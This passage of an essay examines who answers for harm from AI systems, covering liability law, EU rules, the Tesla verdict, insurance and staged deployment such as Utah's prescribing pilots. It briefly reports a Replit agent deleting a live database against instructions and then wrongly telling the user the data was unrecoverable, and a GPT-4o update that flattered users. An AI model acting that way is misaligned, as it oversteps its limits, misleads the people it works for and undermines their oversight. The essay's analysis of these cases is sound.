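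One of his examples is a program Amazon developed to sort job applications. It learned from years of CVs, mostly from men, and marked down CVs with words that referred to women. Amazon scrapped it. Google Translate used to translate the same gender-neutral Turkish pronoun as "he" in "he is a doctor" but "she" in "she is a nurse", and Google changed it to offer both versions. People recognised these results as wrong from what they already knew about fairness or Turkish grammar, without needing to trace the calculation.

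Walmsley wants contestability built into a system's design as well as the rules for its use. Developers can train a model on people's corrections, so that objections change its later behaviour. This helps later applicants more than the person who objected, who still needs someone with the authority to reverse the original decision.

COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, shows how hard it can be to challenge a score without an explanation of it. Its owner treats the calculation as a trade secret. Eric Loomis, whom a Wisconsin court sentenced to prison after considering his score, argued that the secrecy denied him due process. In 2016 the state's supreme court rejected his appeal. It noted that he could check whether the program had the right facts about him, and it required warnings about the program's limits in future cases. But Loomis couldn't show that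 the program gave the wrong weight to correct facts. A prediction is also much harder to contest than a translation, because nobody can prove at a sentencing hearing that a defendant won't commit another crime.

The European Court of Justice dealt with this problem on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated credit check found she couldn't afford it. EU data protection law entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but lawyers had long disagreed about whether that meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual decision.

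The court ruled that the credit agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data, in a way she could understand. A complicated formula wouldn't be enough. It might be enough to give her a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how much the result would have changed with different personal data. If the agency believed the information contained trade secrets, it had to give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which would decide how much she could see. The court connected these requirements to her right to contest the decision, which she couldn't do effectively without knowing the reasons for it.

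This is a sensible compromise between Walmsley and the defenders of explanation. The customer doesn't have to understand the whole model, but she gets enough information to challenge the decision, and the company can't decide for itself what to keep secret. The protection is still incomplete, because the company may be able to choose which of several true counterfactuals she hears.

Article 86 of the AI Act extends the right to an explanation to some decisions made partly by a person. It covers decisions based on most kinds of high-risk system, if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone who believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right was due to apply from 2 August 2026. It doesn't by itself entitle people to have the decision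 changed, so they have to rely on other laws for that, such as those on discrimination or employment.

Even a generous right to contest decisions does little about irreversible harm. The woman who died in Tempe couldn't appeal when the car classified her as a bicycle. Her family could only seek compensation, which depends on liability law. For systems that can kill or injure people within seconds, a right to object would have to apply before anyone uses them, for example at a public hearing on whether to allow tests on city roads.

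Individual complaints also work poorly for small losses spread over many people. If a pricing program overcharges ten million customers by €2 each, its owner gains €20 million, but hardly any customer will spend an afternoon recovering €2. Larger losses can also go uncorrected when few people complain. Suppose a program wrongly refuses 10,000 loans, 5% of those applicants complain, and reviewers reverse 60% of the refusals they complain about. Only 300 people get their loans. The complaints could still reveal the pattern if somebody collected them, and a consumer group or regulator could then act for the other 9,700.

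People don't complain about harm they don't notice. In 2015 Datta and colleagues reported that Google showed advertisements for highly paid jobs more often to simulated male users than to simulated female users whose profiles were otherwise the same. A real woman looking for work wouldn't have known to complain, because she couldn't see the advertisements Google was showing to men.

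## Who should pay for harm that nobody foresaw?

People can't seek compensation for a harm they never notice, and even those who know exactly which machine injured them may struggle to find anyone who owes them compensation. Less than two weeks after its car killed a woman in Tempe, Uber settled with her family, so no court had to decide whether the company was legally at fault. Uber might well have lost in court, since it knew that people didn't always use crossings. Cases are harder when everybody took reasonable care and the machine still did something nobody expected.

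### The responsibility gap

People usually divide responsibility for a machine between its user and its maker according to what the machine is supposed to do. *The responsibility gap*, a 2004 paper by Andreas Matthias, gives the example of a candle. If it burns normally and sets the house on fire, the person who lit it is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do. If it explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. The instructions, written or unwritten, give the user control over the device by describing how it will behave.

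This arrangement works badly for a machine that keeps learning after its sale. Matthias imagines a robot pet that experiments with ways of walking and discovers that galloping saves battery power. It gallops into a small child and injures the child. The parents didn't know it would start to gallop, and the manufacturer never programmed it to. Matthias argues that people deserve blame only if they knew the relevant facts and could have acted differently, and here perhaps nobody met both conditions. Society must then either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a "responsibility gap".

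The robot pet is a weaker example than it first appears. Its manufacturer chose to let a machine experiment with its own movements in people's homes, where there are often small children. The manufacturer could have limited the robot's speed without predicting the gallop. Matthias comes close to admitting this in a footnote about a learning lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor. He says the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers, though not for stranding the executive. Many apparent gaps in responsibility get smaller if we ask who decided to release the machine, and on what terms.

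The remaining gap is also older than learning machines. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) point out that bureaucracies and companies have long caused harm to which many people contributed but for which no one was clearly to blame. AI makes this more common by giving people new and legitimate excuses. They also argue that Matthias describes only a gap in blame. It is a separate problem when a doctor can't explain a computer's diagnosis to a patient, when a citizen can't get reasons from a government agency, or when an engineer doesn't think preventing harm is part of the job, and solving one of these problems may not solve the others.

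One reply to Matthias is that people can be responsible because of their role, even if they did nothing wrong. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, assumes that machines can't be responsible, so the people who develop and use them must be. He stresses that these people owe reasons to anyone the machines affect. For instance, an airline has to answer to the families of passengers who die when an autopilot fails, even if no employee was careless. He accepts that this doesn't settle which of the many people involved should answer.

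*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) suggests that a society can designate a person or company as accountable because they have enough money to pay, can explain what happened, or hold a senior position, even if someone else directly caused the harm. Ministers, for example, sometimes resign over their officials' mistakes.

Assigning responsibility by role is a good way to decide who should explain an accident and pay for it, but a bad way to decide who deserves blame. If a company names one manager as responsible for everything its robots do, it would be unfair to blame that manager for an accident nobody could have prevented, but it may still be fair to make the company pay. Matthias mostly discusses moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look harder to close than it is. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019)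 distinguishes a responsibility gap, where nobody deserves blame, from a liability gap, where the victim goes without compensation. A legislature can close the liability gap even when nobody deserves blame.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry about relying on compensation alone, because engineers may care less about whether their systems hurt people if compensation becomes a routine business expense. That is a reason to keep asking engineers to justify their choices, but victims should still be compensated.

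### Why negligence depends on foresight

In England, the United States and other countries with similar legal systems, injured people most often rely on the law of negligence. They have to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused their injury. A defendant generally doesn't have to pay for a kind of harm that no reasonable person would have foreseen.

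This limit is partly a matter of fairness. It also fits the purpose of negligence law, which is to make people take sensible precautions, because nobody can take precautions against a danger that nobody has thought of. Only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, so a carmaker can't escape liability by saying it didn't foresee which pedestrian would step into the road, or when.

The test is a serious obstacle for people injured by learning systems. Burton and colleagues explain that in English law someone who sues a manufacturer for negligent design must show that the manufacturer should have foreseen the risk by the time the product left its control, for example by proving that its testing was inadequate. If the product was safe then and the manufacturer had no reason to expect it to become dangerous, the claim fails, although the manufacturer may have a duty to recall the product once the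 danger is known. The galloping robot could easily fall into this category.

Replacing employees with machines can also remove a protection that victims have. If a courier carelessly knocks down a cyclist, the courier's employer normally has to pay, even if it chose, trained and supervised the courier perfectly. This rule, called vicarious liability, applies only if the courier committed a legal wrong, which a robot can't do because it isn't a legal person. A cyclist hit by a delivery robot therefore has to prove that the company itself was careless or that the robot was defective. Burton and colleagues object that this rewards companies for replacing people with machines, even when the machines are more dangerous.

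### Known and unknown risks in numbers

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of the accident it would have prevented and L is the loss. If the precaution only makes the accident less likely, its cost should be compared with the reduction in the expected loss.

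Suppose a company's delivery robots have a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that does €5 million of harm. The expected loss is €100,000 a year. Better sensors would cost €60,000 a year and cut the chance to 0.5%, which lowers the expected loss to €25,000. A reasonable company would buy the sensors, because they reduce the expected harm by €75,000 a year for €60,000.

Under negligence, a company that buys the sensors owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it pays €60,000 a year for sensors instead of an expected €100,000 in compensation. Under strict liability, it has to pay for every accident its robots cause, however careful it was, so its expected cost is €85,000 with the sensors and €100,000 without them. The company buys the sensors under both rules, and the only difference is that the remaining €25,000 in expected harm falls on the victims under negligence and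 on the company under strict liability.

Now suppose the robots also have a fault that nobody has noticed, such as failing to recognise people on crutches. It creates a 1% chance each year of an accident that does €4 million of harm, so the expected loss is €40,000. An investigation would cost €10,000 and have an even chance of finding the fault, which the company could then fix for €5,000. If a court would consider the accident unforeseeable unless the company had found the fault, these are the expected costs for the year:

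| Rule and choice | Company pays | Victims bear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, no investigation | €0 | €40,000 | €40,000 |
| Negligence, investigation | €12,500 | €20,000 | €32,500 |
| Strict liability, no investigation | €40,000 | €0 | €40,000 |
| Strict liability, investigation | €32,500 | €0 | €32,500 |

The €12,500 is the cost of the investigation plus half the cost of the repair, since the company finds the fault only half the time. The investigation lowers the total cost by €7,500, and under strict liability the company gains that full amount. Under negligence, the investigation leaves the company €12,500 worse off.

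A defender of the negligence rule can reply that investigation is itself a precaution. If a reasonable company would have tested its robots on people with crutches, a court can say that this one ought to have foreseen the accident. That is right in principle, and it would remove much of the difference between the rules. But the victim would have to prove how much the missing investigation would have cost and what it would probably have found, neither of which the victim has to prove under strict liability.

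A more awkward problem is that the company doesn't know these figures. Under strict liability, it knows it will pay for any harm, but it still has to guess how likely harm is. Suppose it guesses that the chance of an accident from an undiscovered fault is 0.2% instead of 1%. It then expects to lose only €8,000 a year. An even chance of saving €3,000 after paying for the repair doesn't justify a €10,000 investigation. Strict liability therefore encourages a company to look for faults only to the extent that it suspects they exist.

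Cooper and colleagues support strict liability for a range of harms that many people contributed to, because it moves the cost of "bad luck" from victims to those best placed to prevent the harm. When nobody could have prevented the harm, the argument has to rest on fairness instead. The company, unlike a person on crutches, earns money from the robots and can spread the cost of accidents over thousands of deliveries.

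### What strict liability cannot do

Strict liability can't prevent the first accident of a kind that nobody suspects, because it affects what people do only through what they expect to pay. After the first accident, every company with similar robots knows about the danger, and negligence law will also give them a reason to fix it.

Strict liability can also make some activities not worth doing. Suppose the delivery company earns €80,000 a year before it pays for sensors or accidents. Counting only the known risk, under negligence it buys the sensors and makes €20,000. Under strict liability it expects to lose €5,000, so it stops using robots. That may be the right result if the robots do more harm than good, but it would be wrong if they were replaced by human couriers who caused more accidents, and whose employers paid only when a courier had been careless.

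Burton and colleagues therefore want the law to be "tech neutral", so that it favours a new technology only if the technology is safer. They propose treating an autonomous system as if it were a person, but only to make whoever uses it pay as an employer would. This would restore the cyclist's protection without making robots more expensive to operate than equally dangerous couriers. The idea is attractive for jobs that people used to do, but it is harder to apply when a system does something no person could do, because a court would have no ordinary standard of human care to compare it with.

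No liability rule can make a company pay money it doesn't have. If the delivery company has only €1 million, a €5 million accident will bankrupt it and leave the victims at least €4 million short. Under both strict liability and negligence, a small company with a dangerous product also has less financial reason to prevent accidents. Without the better sensors, the delivery company expects to lose 2% of €1 million, or €20,000 a year. The sensors cost €60,000, so it has no financial reason to buy them.

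### Rane's foreseeability paradox

The table's zero, for a company that doesn't investigate and isn't strictly liable, illustrates the main argument of Sunayana Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox*. Ordinary people can't reliably predict how an AI system will go wrong, because they expect it to make the kinds of mistakes that people make. Developers could predict much more if they spent the time and money. But if the law makes them pay only for harm they could foresee, they may be better off not investigating.

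One of her examples is a program that learned to recognise photographs of wolves by detecting snow, because the wolves in its training pictures were usually standing in snow. A user who saw it identify wolves correctly would have no reason to suspect this. A developer could find out by testing it on photographs of wolves without snow.

Rane proposes to change developers' incentives with legal presumptions, which are assumptions that hold until someone disproves them. Courts would presume that AI behaves less predictably than people do, and that nobody should use it where its decisions could seriously harm someone. Regulators would assume that people will mistakenly credit AI with human understanding, so developers would have to allow for that in their safety tests. A developer could rebut the presumptions with evidence of thorough testing, including published studies of how the system behaves,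 independent tests on a representative sample of real uses, and data and code that outsiders can check. Selling the system for a new purpose would require a new review.

A developer that hadn't looked for faults would then be in the worst position instead of the best. This is also a good partial defence of transparency, because required testing and disclosure make more harms foreseeable as well as revealing those that already are. If one robot company published results showing that its software failed to recognise people on crutches, its competitors would find it hard to argue in court that they had no reason to check.

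Test records would also help courts judge foreseeability more fairly. Rane cites experiments in which people rated a harm as more foreseeable when the victim was vulnerable, such as a child or a disabled person. The victim's vulnerability can't have changed what the defendant knew, and a record made before the accident is better evidence of that knowledge than a juror's impression afterwards.

Her treatment of the Uber crash is less convincing. She says its precise cause is still unclear and speculates that the software might have failed to recognise jaywalkers with red hair. But the NTSB had already explained the failure in 2019, and ignorance wasn't Uber's main problem.

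It is also unclear how much protection a developer should get in return for disclosure. Rane suggests that a company which shares evidence of its car's weaknesses may become less responsible for later accidents, because it has made the danger more foreseeable to others. This makes sense if a city uses the evidence to keep the car off busy streets, but not if responsibility shifts to a pedestrian, who can't be expected to read a carmaker's test results. Her proposal partly guards against this, since the company would have to prove that it gave enough warning before it could shift responsibility to a pedestrian. A safer rule would let disclosure count in the developer's favour only if somebody could have used it to prevent the accident.

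The paradox is strongest under negligence. A strictly liable company has to pay whether or not it knew about the fault, so it gains much less from ignorance. It may still prefer not to have a report in its files that shows a jury what it knew.

### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. Under both laws, a manufacturer has to pay for injuries caused by a defective product even if it wasn't careless. The new rules apply to products put on the market after 8 December 2026, and the old ones still cover earlier products.

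Under the directive, a product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Software counts as a product unless it is free and open-source and its developers supply it outside any commercial activity. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after its sale. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably appeared after the sale, but not if the cause was software still under its control, which includes software it can supply updates for. The maker of the galloping robot therefore probably couldn't avoid liability by showing that the robot learned to gallop after it was sold.

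The directive also makes it easier to sue over complicated products. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to hand over relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective. Even after disclosure, the product's complexity may make it excessively difficult to prove the defect or its link to the injury. The court must then presume whichever the claimant can't prove, as long as the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption.

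So the claimant doesn't need a full explanation of how a neural network caused an accident. This is a sensible way to deal with opaque systems, because the manufacturer pays if nobody can explain them. But the claimant still needs some evidence that a defect is likely, and may need an expert to get it.

The most important provision for harm that nobody foresaw is a defence. A manufacturer doesn't have to pay if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. The test can cover the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product. Because the test is objective, a manufacturer can't rely on its own ignorance if others knew enough to find the defect.

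This defence will be hard to apply to AI. Suppose a company retrains a language model and causes a side effect as surprising as emergent misalignment was before 2025. The model then gives somebody dangerous medical advice on a subject unrelated to its new training. The company can argue that no researcher knew of such an effect, and the injured person can reply that anyone could have discovered it by asking the model a few medical questions. The directive's test is whether people could have discovered the defect, even if they had no reason to look for it, so the injured person seems to have the better argument. If courts agree, the defence will protect few AI companies. Otherwise, victims will bear the cost of new kinds of failure.

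Countries can also exclude the defence. They may keep existing laws that do so, or introduce new ones for specific types of product if this serves the public interest and is proportionate. The same robot could therefore injure two people in neighbouring countries in the same way, and only one might receive compensation.

The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the loss of private data. It doesn't cover financial loss alone. The executive stranded by the lift would get nothing for the missed meeting, and neither would someone wrongly refused a loan by a program.

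A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of those cases. The European Commission put it forward in 2022 for claims that depend on fault, including some about discrimination. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and would sometimes have presumed that a company's fault had caused what its system did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People with such claims have to rely on national law, which differs from country to country.

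### California and the machine that acted alone

Since 1 January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred one defence in lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI. A defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

California's *AB 316* closes the simplest version of the responsibility gap by preventing defendants from blaming the machine, but they can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. A company can't argue that its robot decided to gallop by itself, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen the galloping. In a negligence case, that argument may work just as well. The law therefore leaves open who should pay for unforeseeable harm.

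### How a jury divided the blame

*Benavides v. Tesla* concerned a crash in which a person and a machine both failed. In April 2019, a Tesla with its Autopilot driver-assistance system switched on ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida. It hit a parked car and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. The driver was reaching for his dropped phone and had his foot on the accelerator.

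Tesla argued that the driver was to blame. On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found him 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal, and a jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts.

The jury put two-thirds of the responsibility on the driver, so Rane is only partly right that it found Tesla's attempt to shift the blame unconvincing. It rejected the idea that the driver's carelessness excused the company entirely. The danger was also well known by then. In 2017, after an earlier fatal crash, the NTSB had recommended that manufacturers restrict such systems to the kinds of road they were designed for. The case is therefore better evidence of how juries treat foreseeable misuse than of how they would treat a failure nobody had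 imagined.

The European rules would divide the compensation differently. If a defective product and a third person together cause an injury, the manufacturer's liability isn't reduced because of what the third person did. If a court found the car defective, Tesla would owe the victims full compensation, and it could try to recover part of that from the driver under national law. Tesla would therefore bear the risk that the driver couldn't pay. But the directive provides only for compensation, and most of what the jury ordered Tesla to pay was punitive damages.

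The case also shows why access to evidence matters. Tesla said it didn't have some of the key crash data, and the victims' lawyers had to hire a specialist, who recovered it from the car's computer. A family that couldn't afford a specialist might have lost.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance can help when the responsible company is bankrupt or when nobody is at fault. Matthias mentions it as one way societies share the cost of accidents for which they blame no one. Drivers in the United Kingdom already have to be insured. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which Burton and colleagues describe, makes the insurer pay people injured by an automated vehicle while it is driving itself, so victims don't have to prove that a driver was careless. Burton and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't cover people injured by other autonomous machines, such as hospital or delivery robots.

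Compulsory insurance can also restore the incentive that a poor company lacks. Suppose the delivery company with €1 million has to buy cover for the full €5 million. If we ignore the insurer's expenses and profit, a fair premium is €100,000 a year without the better sensors and €25,000 with them. The company now saves €75,000 by spending €60,000, so it buys the sensors. But this works only if the insurer can check that the sensors are installed and knows how much they reduce the risk.

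Insurers usually estimate risk from past claims. They know roughly how often 19-year-old drivers crash because millions of 19-year-olds have driven. A new kind of robot has no claims history, and a software update can make last year's claims a poor guide to next year's. An insurer that sets the premium too low may be unable to pay claims, but adding a large safety margin may make a useful machine too expensive to sell.

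Shared faults are a bigger problem than missing data. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 robots, each with a 1% chance of causing a €100,000 claim this year. If the robots fail independently, the insurer should expect about 100 claims, or €10 million, and is very unlikely to pay more than €14 million. But if they all run the same software and a single fault would make them all fail together, the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of paying €1 billion, even though the average is still €10 million.

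An insurer can't solve this by selling more policies for the same robot, because each one adds to what it could lose in a single disaster. It could cap what it pays, but then victims would bear the rest of the loss. It could share the risk with other insurers, or the government could promise to cover losses above a certain amount, as some governments do for nuclear accidents. The government would then be subsidizing the industry by an amount nobody could calculate. Some insurers would rather not take the risk. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that several large American insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

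The directive leaves much of this to national governments. If the liable company is insolvent or no longer exists, governments may compensate victims through a special scheme, preferably without public money. The Commission must report by 9 December 2030 on how the directive is working, including whether companies can get product liability insurance.

Until insurers have better data, they can limit their potential losses by covering fewer robots. A shared fault in 100 robots would cost at most €10 million instead of €1 billion, and the insurer could cover more once those 100 had worked safely for a year.

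## Can systems be deployed so that unforeseen harm is caught and reversed?

Autonomous systems could be introduced into society as an experiment, starting with small numbers. For example, an insurer could cover 100 robots before it covers 10,000. The aim would be to notice harm early and correct its cause, even if nobody had predicted the harm.

### Deployment as an experiment

Van de Poel argues that people should treat the introduction of AI into society as an experiment, because nobody can fully predict its effects. They would then ask whether a particular way of trying out a technology is acceptable, rather than whether the technology is acceptable in general. A city might reasonably allow 20 delivery robots in one district but refuse 2,000 across the whole city.

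He is mainly concerned with systems that keep changing after release, because a system that was safe or fair at first can adapt until it no longer is. He therefore proposes "meta-values", which govern how a system may change. The table applies them to Matthias's robot pet, which learned to gallop.

| Meta-value | What it asks for | The robot pet |
|---|---|---|
| Monitorability | People can follow how the system changes | The maker gets a record of each new way of walking |
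| Transparency | People can find out why it changed | The record shows that galloping saved battery power |
| Reversibility | People can return it to an earlier state | The maker restores last week's version |
| Adaptability | People can still alter it during use | The maker adds a speed limit |
| Accountability | Somebody must answer for the changes | The maker has to justify letting the pet experiment near children |

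Developers would build these in as fixed constraints that the system couldn't change through learning. Van de Poel leaves fairness and the avoidance of harm off the list because what counts as fair or harmful depends on the context and may change. Reversibility, by contrast, is useful whatever people come to value later.

Transparency is therefore still needed, but about the system's history. Restoring last week's version of the robot pet achieves little if galloping still saves battery power, because the pet will probably learn to gallop again. Somebody has to find out why its behaviour changed. Van de Poel also wants explanations of important individual decisions, such as those in a court case.

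The constraint "stay reversible" seems hard to write into a neural network, but it is easier to impose from outside. For example, developers can store old versions on a computer that the system can't alter and require a person to approve each new version. A company that freezes its models and replaces them every few months can follow the same rules.

Some researchers would rather give machines moral judgment, so that the machines keep their own development within acceptable limits. Van de Poel rejects this as a cure for unintended consequences. He thinks engineers are far from building moral intelligence, partly because nobody fully understands human moral ability. Even if they succeeded, ignorance and indeterminacy would remain. A robot pet with moral judgment will still run into a child it hasn't detected behind the sofa. He also expects the added complexity to create new surprises, since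 complicated systems with tightly connected parts cope badly with unexpected events.

His first reason is weaker than it was in 2023, because language models now discuss moral problems fluently. The second still holds, but only as an objection to relying on moral judgment alone. A robot that stops when it is unsure who is in its way makes its supervisors' job easier, as long as they can overrule it.

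### The working parts

In a staged release, few people use the system at first, and more join as evidence accumulates. Each stage should add new conditions as well as more users. If a company's first 100 robots all work in a dry, flat suburb, the next stage should include hills and rain.

Meanwhile, somebody has to monitor what happens to people, not just whether the system did its task. For a program that shortens a hospital's waiting list, they would count how many patients got treatment as well as how many are still waiting.

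A stop rule specifies in advance which results will halt the system. Suppose a service handles 100 cases a week and normally gets a serious complaint about 1% of them. A fault then raises the rate to 5%. The company has to decide how many complaints in a week should trigger a halt:

| Halt at | Chance of halting in a normal week | Chance of halting in the first week of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 3 complaints | 8% | 88% |
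| 4 complaints | 2% | 74% |
| 5 complaints | 0.3% | 56% |

With a limit of three, the company will halt a healthy service about once every 13 weeks. With a limit of five, it will often miss the fault in the first week. The right choice depends on how bad the harm is and how much a false alarm costs. The company should choose before release, because once the service is earning money, its managers will have a reason to explain complaints away.

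After a halt, the developer may be able to restore an earlier version. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI's tests before release hadn't measured flattery. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but a trial with users had gone well, and the company released it. Users soon complained, and three days after finishing the release OpenAI began to restore the old version. This quickly corrected a fault that nobody had intended or forecast, but users can't see most faults so easily.

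Restoring an old version of a system is less useful when the system has already changed something outside itself. In July 2025 a programming agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database despite instructions to change nothing. It then told him that he couldn't recover the data, but he did. Replit afterwards separated the databases that its agents use for development from those in live use. People should be able to undo an agent's actions without relying on the agent.

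Incident reports let people learn from failures they didn't witness, including those that hurt nobody. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and other aviation staff. They can generally avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, which makes it easier for pilots to trust it.

The driverless-taxi company Cruise is an example of how reporting can fail. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over, which is usually sensible after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later and accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. Cruise later admitted to giving federal investigators a false report.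 Regulators who relied on that report would have thought this was an ordinary collision and missed the car's dangerous response to it.

Finally, someone needs the authority to halt the system. Toyota lets any worker on its production line pull a cord to call for help, and the line stops if nobody solves the problem in time. An engineer who has to persuade the sales department before halting a system has much less control over it.

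### Meaningful human control

Van de Poel calls his goal "meaningful human control". The term comes from debates about military drones, where it means that people decide whether to kill, with adequate information and time to think. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set two conditions for it. The first, which they call tracking, is that the system must respond to the reasons that matter to the relevant people and to the relevant facts around it. The second is that its actions must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands its abilities and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

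By this account, a person in the driver's seat isn't enough. Uber's car in Tempe had an operator, but its software didn't respond properly to a woman crossing the road, which was the most important reason to brake. A lift can meet both conditions with nobody watching it. It stops closing its doors when someone is in the way, and the engineer who certified it knows how it can fail and is accountable for it. Van de Poel applies the idea to a system's development over time. Somebody who understands the danger must be able to stop the robot pet from learning new ways to walk, though nobody has to approve each step it takes.

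A person who can halt a system also needs to know when to halt it. Besides the responsibility and liability gaps, Burton and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people want a system to do and what they have managed to specify. They look to safety assurance to address it, which means arguing explicitly, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a particular use. Such an argument can help people notice a problem before an accident happens. If a company argues that its robots are safe because the pavements are nearly empty at night, it should withdraw them when a street festival begins, even if they have never hit anybody.

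Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, doubts that market forces will make companies take enough care, because companies don't bear the cost of harm that is spread across society. Black swans are rare events that have extreme effects, are hard to predict and seem easy to explain afterwards. Kolt proposes "algorithmic preparedness", which consists of five principles for regulation: anticipation, diversification, scalability, experimentation and recalibrating risk.

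Experimentation is the principle closest to van de Poel's proposal, but the others matter because experiments reveal little about a disaster that hasn't happened yet. Regulators have to anticipate such disasters, and they need several different safeguards in case the monitoring fails. They also need methods that still work when a system has a hundred times as many users.

Kolt gives an early example of monitoring that couldn't keep up with a system's output. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people posted its answers on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. The answers looked reliable but were often wrong, and there were too many to check one by one, so the forum banned all of them. This suggests a useful stop rule that halts a system when people can no longer check what it is doing, without waiting to measure the damage.

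### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has put many of these parts into practice. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax particular state rules for one company for up to 12 months, with at most two extensions of the same length. In one pilot, an app made by Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults who have not seen a doctor. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians review a weekly sample.

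The rules in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* differ in some details. At first, they require two physicians to approve each prescription. The system can advance only after the physicians have agreed with it at least 95% of the time and it has missed none of the conditions that should make it stop. In the last stage, they call for monthly audits of at least 10% of prescriptions.

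The early stages usually reveal common mistakes but often miss rare ones. A mistake that affects one patient in 100 has a 63% chance of occurring at least once among the first 100 patients. A mistake that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 61% chance of not occurring at all among the first 500. In that case, the first patient it harms will probably be treated after physicians have stopped looking at every prescription.

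The outcome then depends on the chance that a physician both sees a given mistake and recognises it. If physicians check a random tenth of prescriptions, that chance is 10% if they recognise every mistake they see and 5% if they recognise only half.

| Chance of catching each mistake | Average number missed before the first catch | Chance that the first 20 all escape |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 0.3% |
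| 10% | 9 | 12% |
| 5% | 19 | 36% |

These numbers don't depend on how rare the mistake is, but a rarer mistake takes longer to find. If the app issues 1,000 prescriptions a week and gets one of them wrong, physicians who check a tenth and recognise every mistake will need ten weeks on average to find one. They would do better to check a larger share of unusual patients than of others.

The 95% threshold can also hide a serious fault. Suppose 20 of 500 patients have a skin tone that the system handles badly. If it gets half of those cases wrong and all the others right, the physicians will still agree with it 98% of the time. They may also make the same mistakes as the system if they judge a prescription from the same photographs and answers, which can't show a rash that develops two weeks later.

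So the pilot also depends on reports of what happened to patients. The company must report any severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours, then stop prescribing automatically and return to full review by physicians. At any time, patients can ask to speak to a physician and the state can end the pilot. The state's contract with the company, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for medical harm.

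Acne is a sensible place to start because most mistakes with a cream cause only mild harm. The system can't prescribe isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, and it must turn away patients who are pregnant, are under 18 or have severe acne. The office says it is less willing to test an AI use if a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

In an earlier pilot, another company, Doctronic, has used AI since January 2026 to handle requests to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions. In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, complaining that it had heard of the agreement only after the system was live. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that physicians were still reviewing every renewal and that the state could change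 or cancel the pilot.

The first results support the decision to start with full review. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a physician, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. TechTarget reports that the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. In six or seven of every 100 requests, then, the AI acting alone would have renewed a prescription that a physician wasn't yet ready to approve. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* adds that the sample was small and that the physicians were Doctronic's own, though the state has begun an independent review.

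The state has since corrected the pilot itself. Doctronic could originally ask to move to the second stage after 250 prescriptions in total, but it now needs 250 in each group of medicines, so a good record with one group can't make up for a lack of evidence about another. The state also removed two drugs from the list, and the medical board now has a working group that discusses proposals with the office before approval.

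### Waymo's freeway suspension

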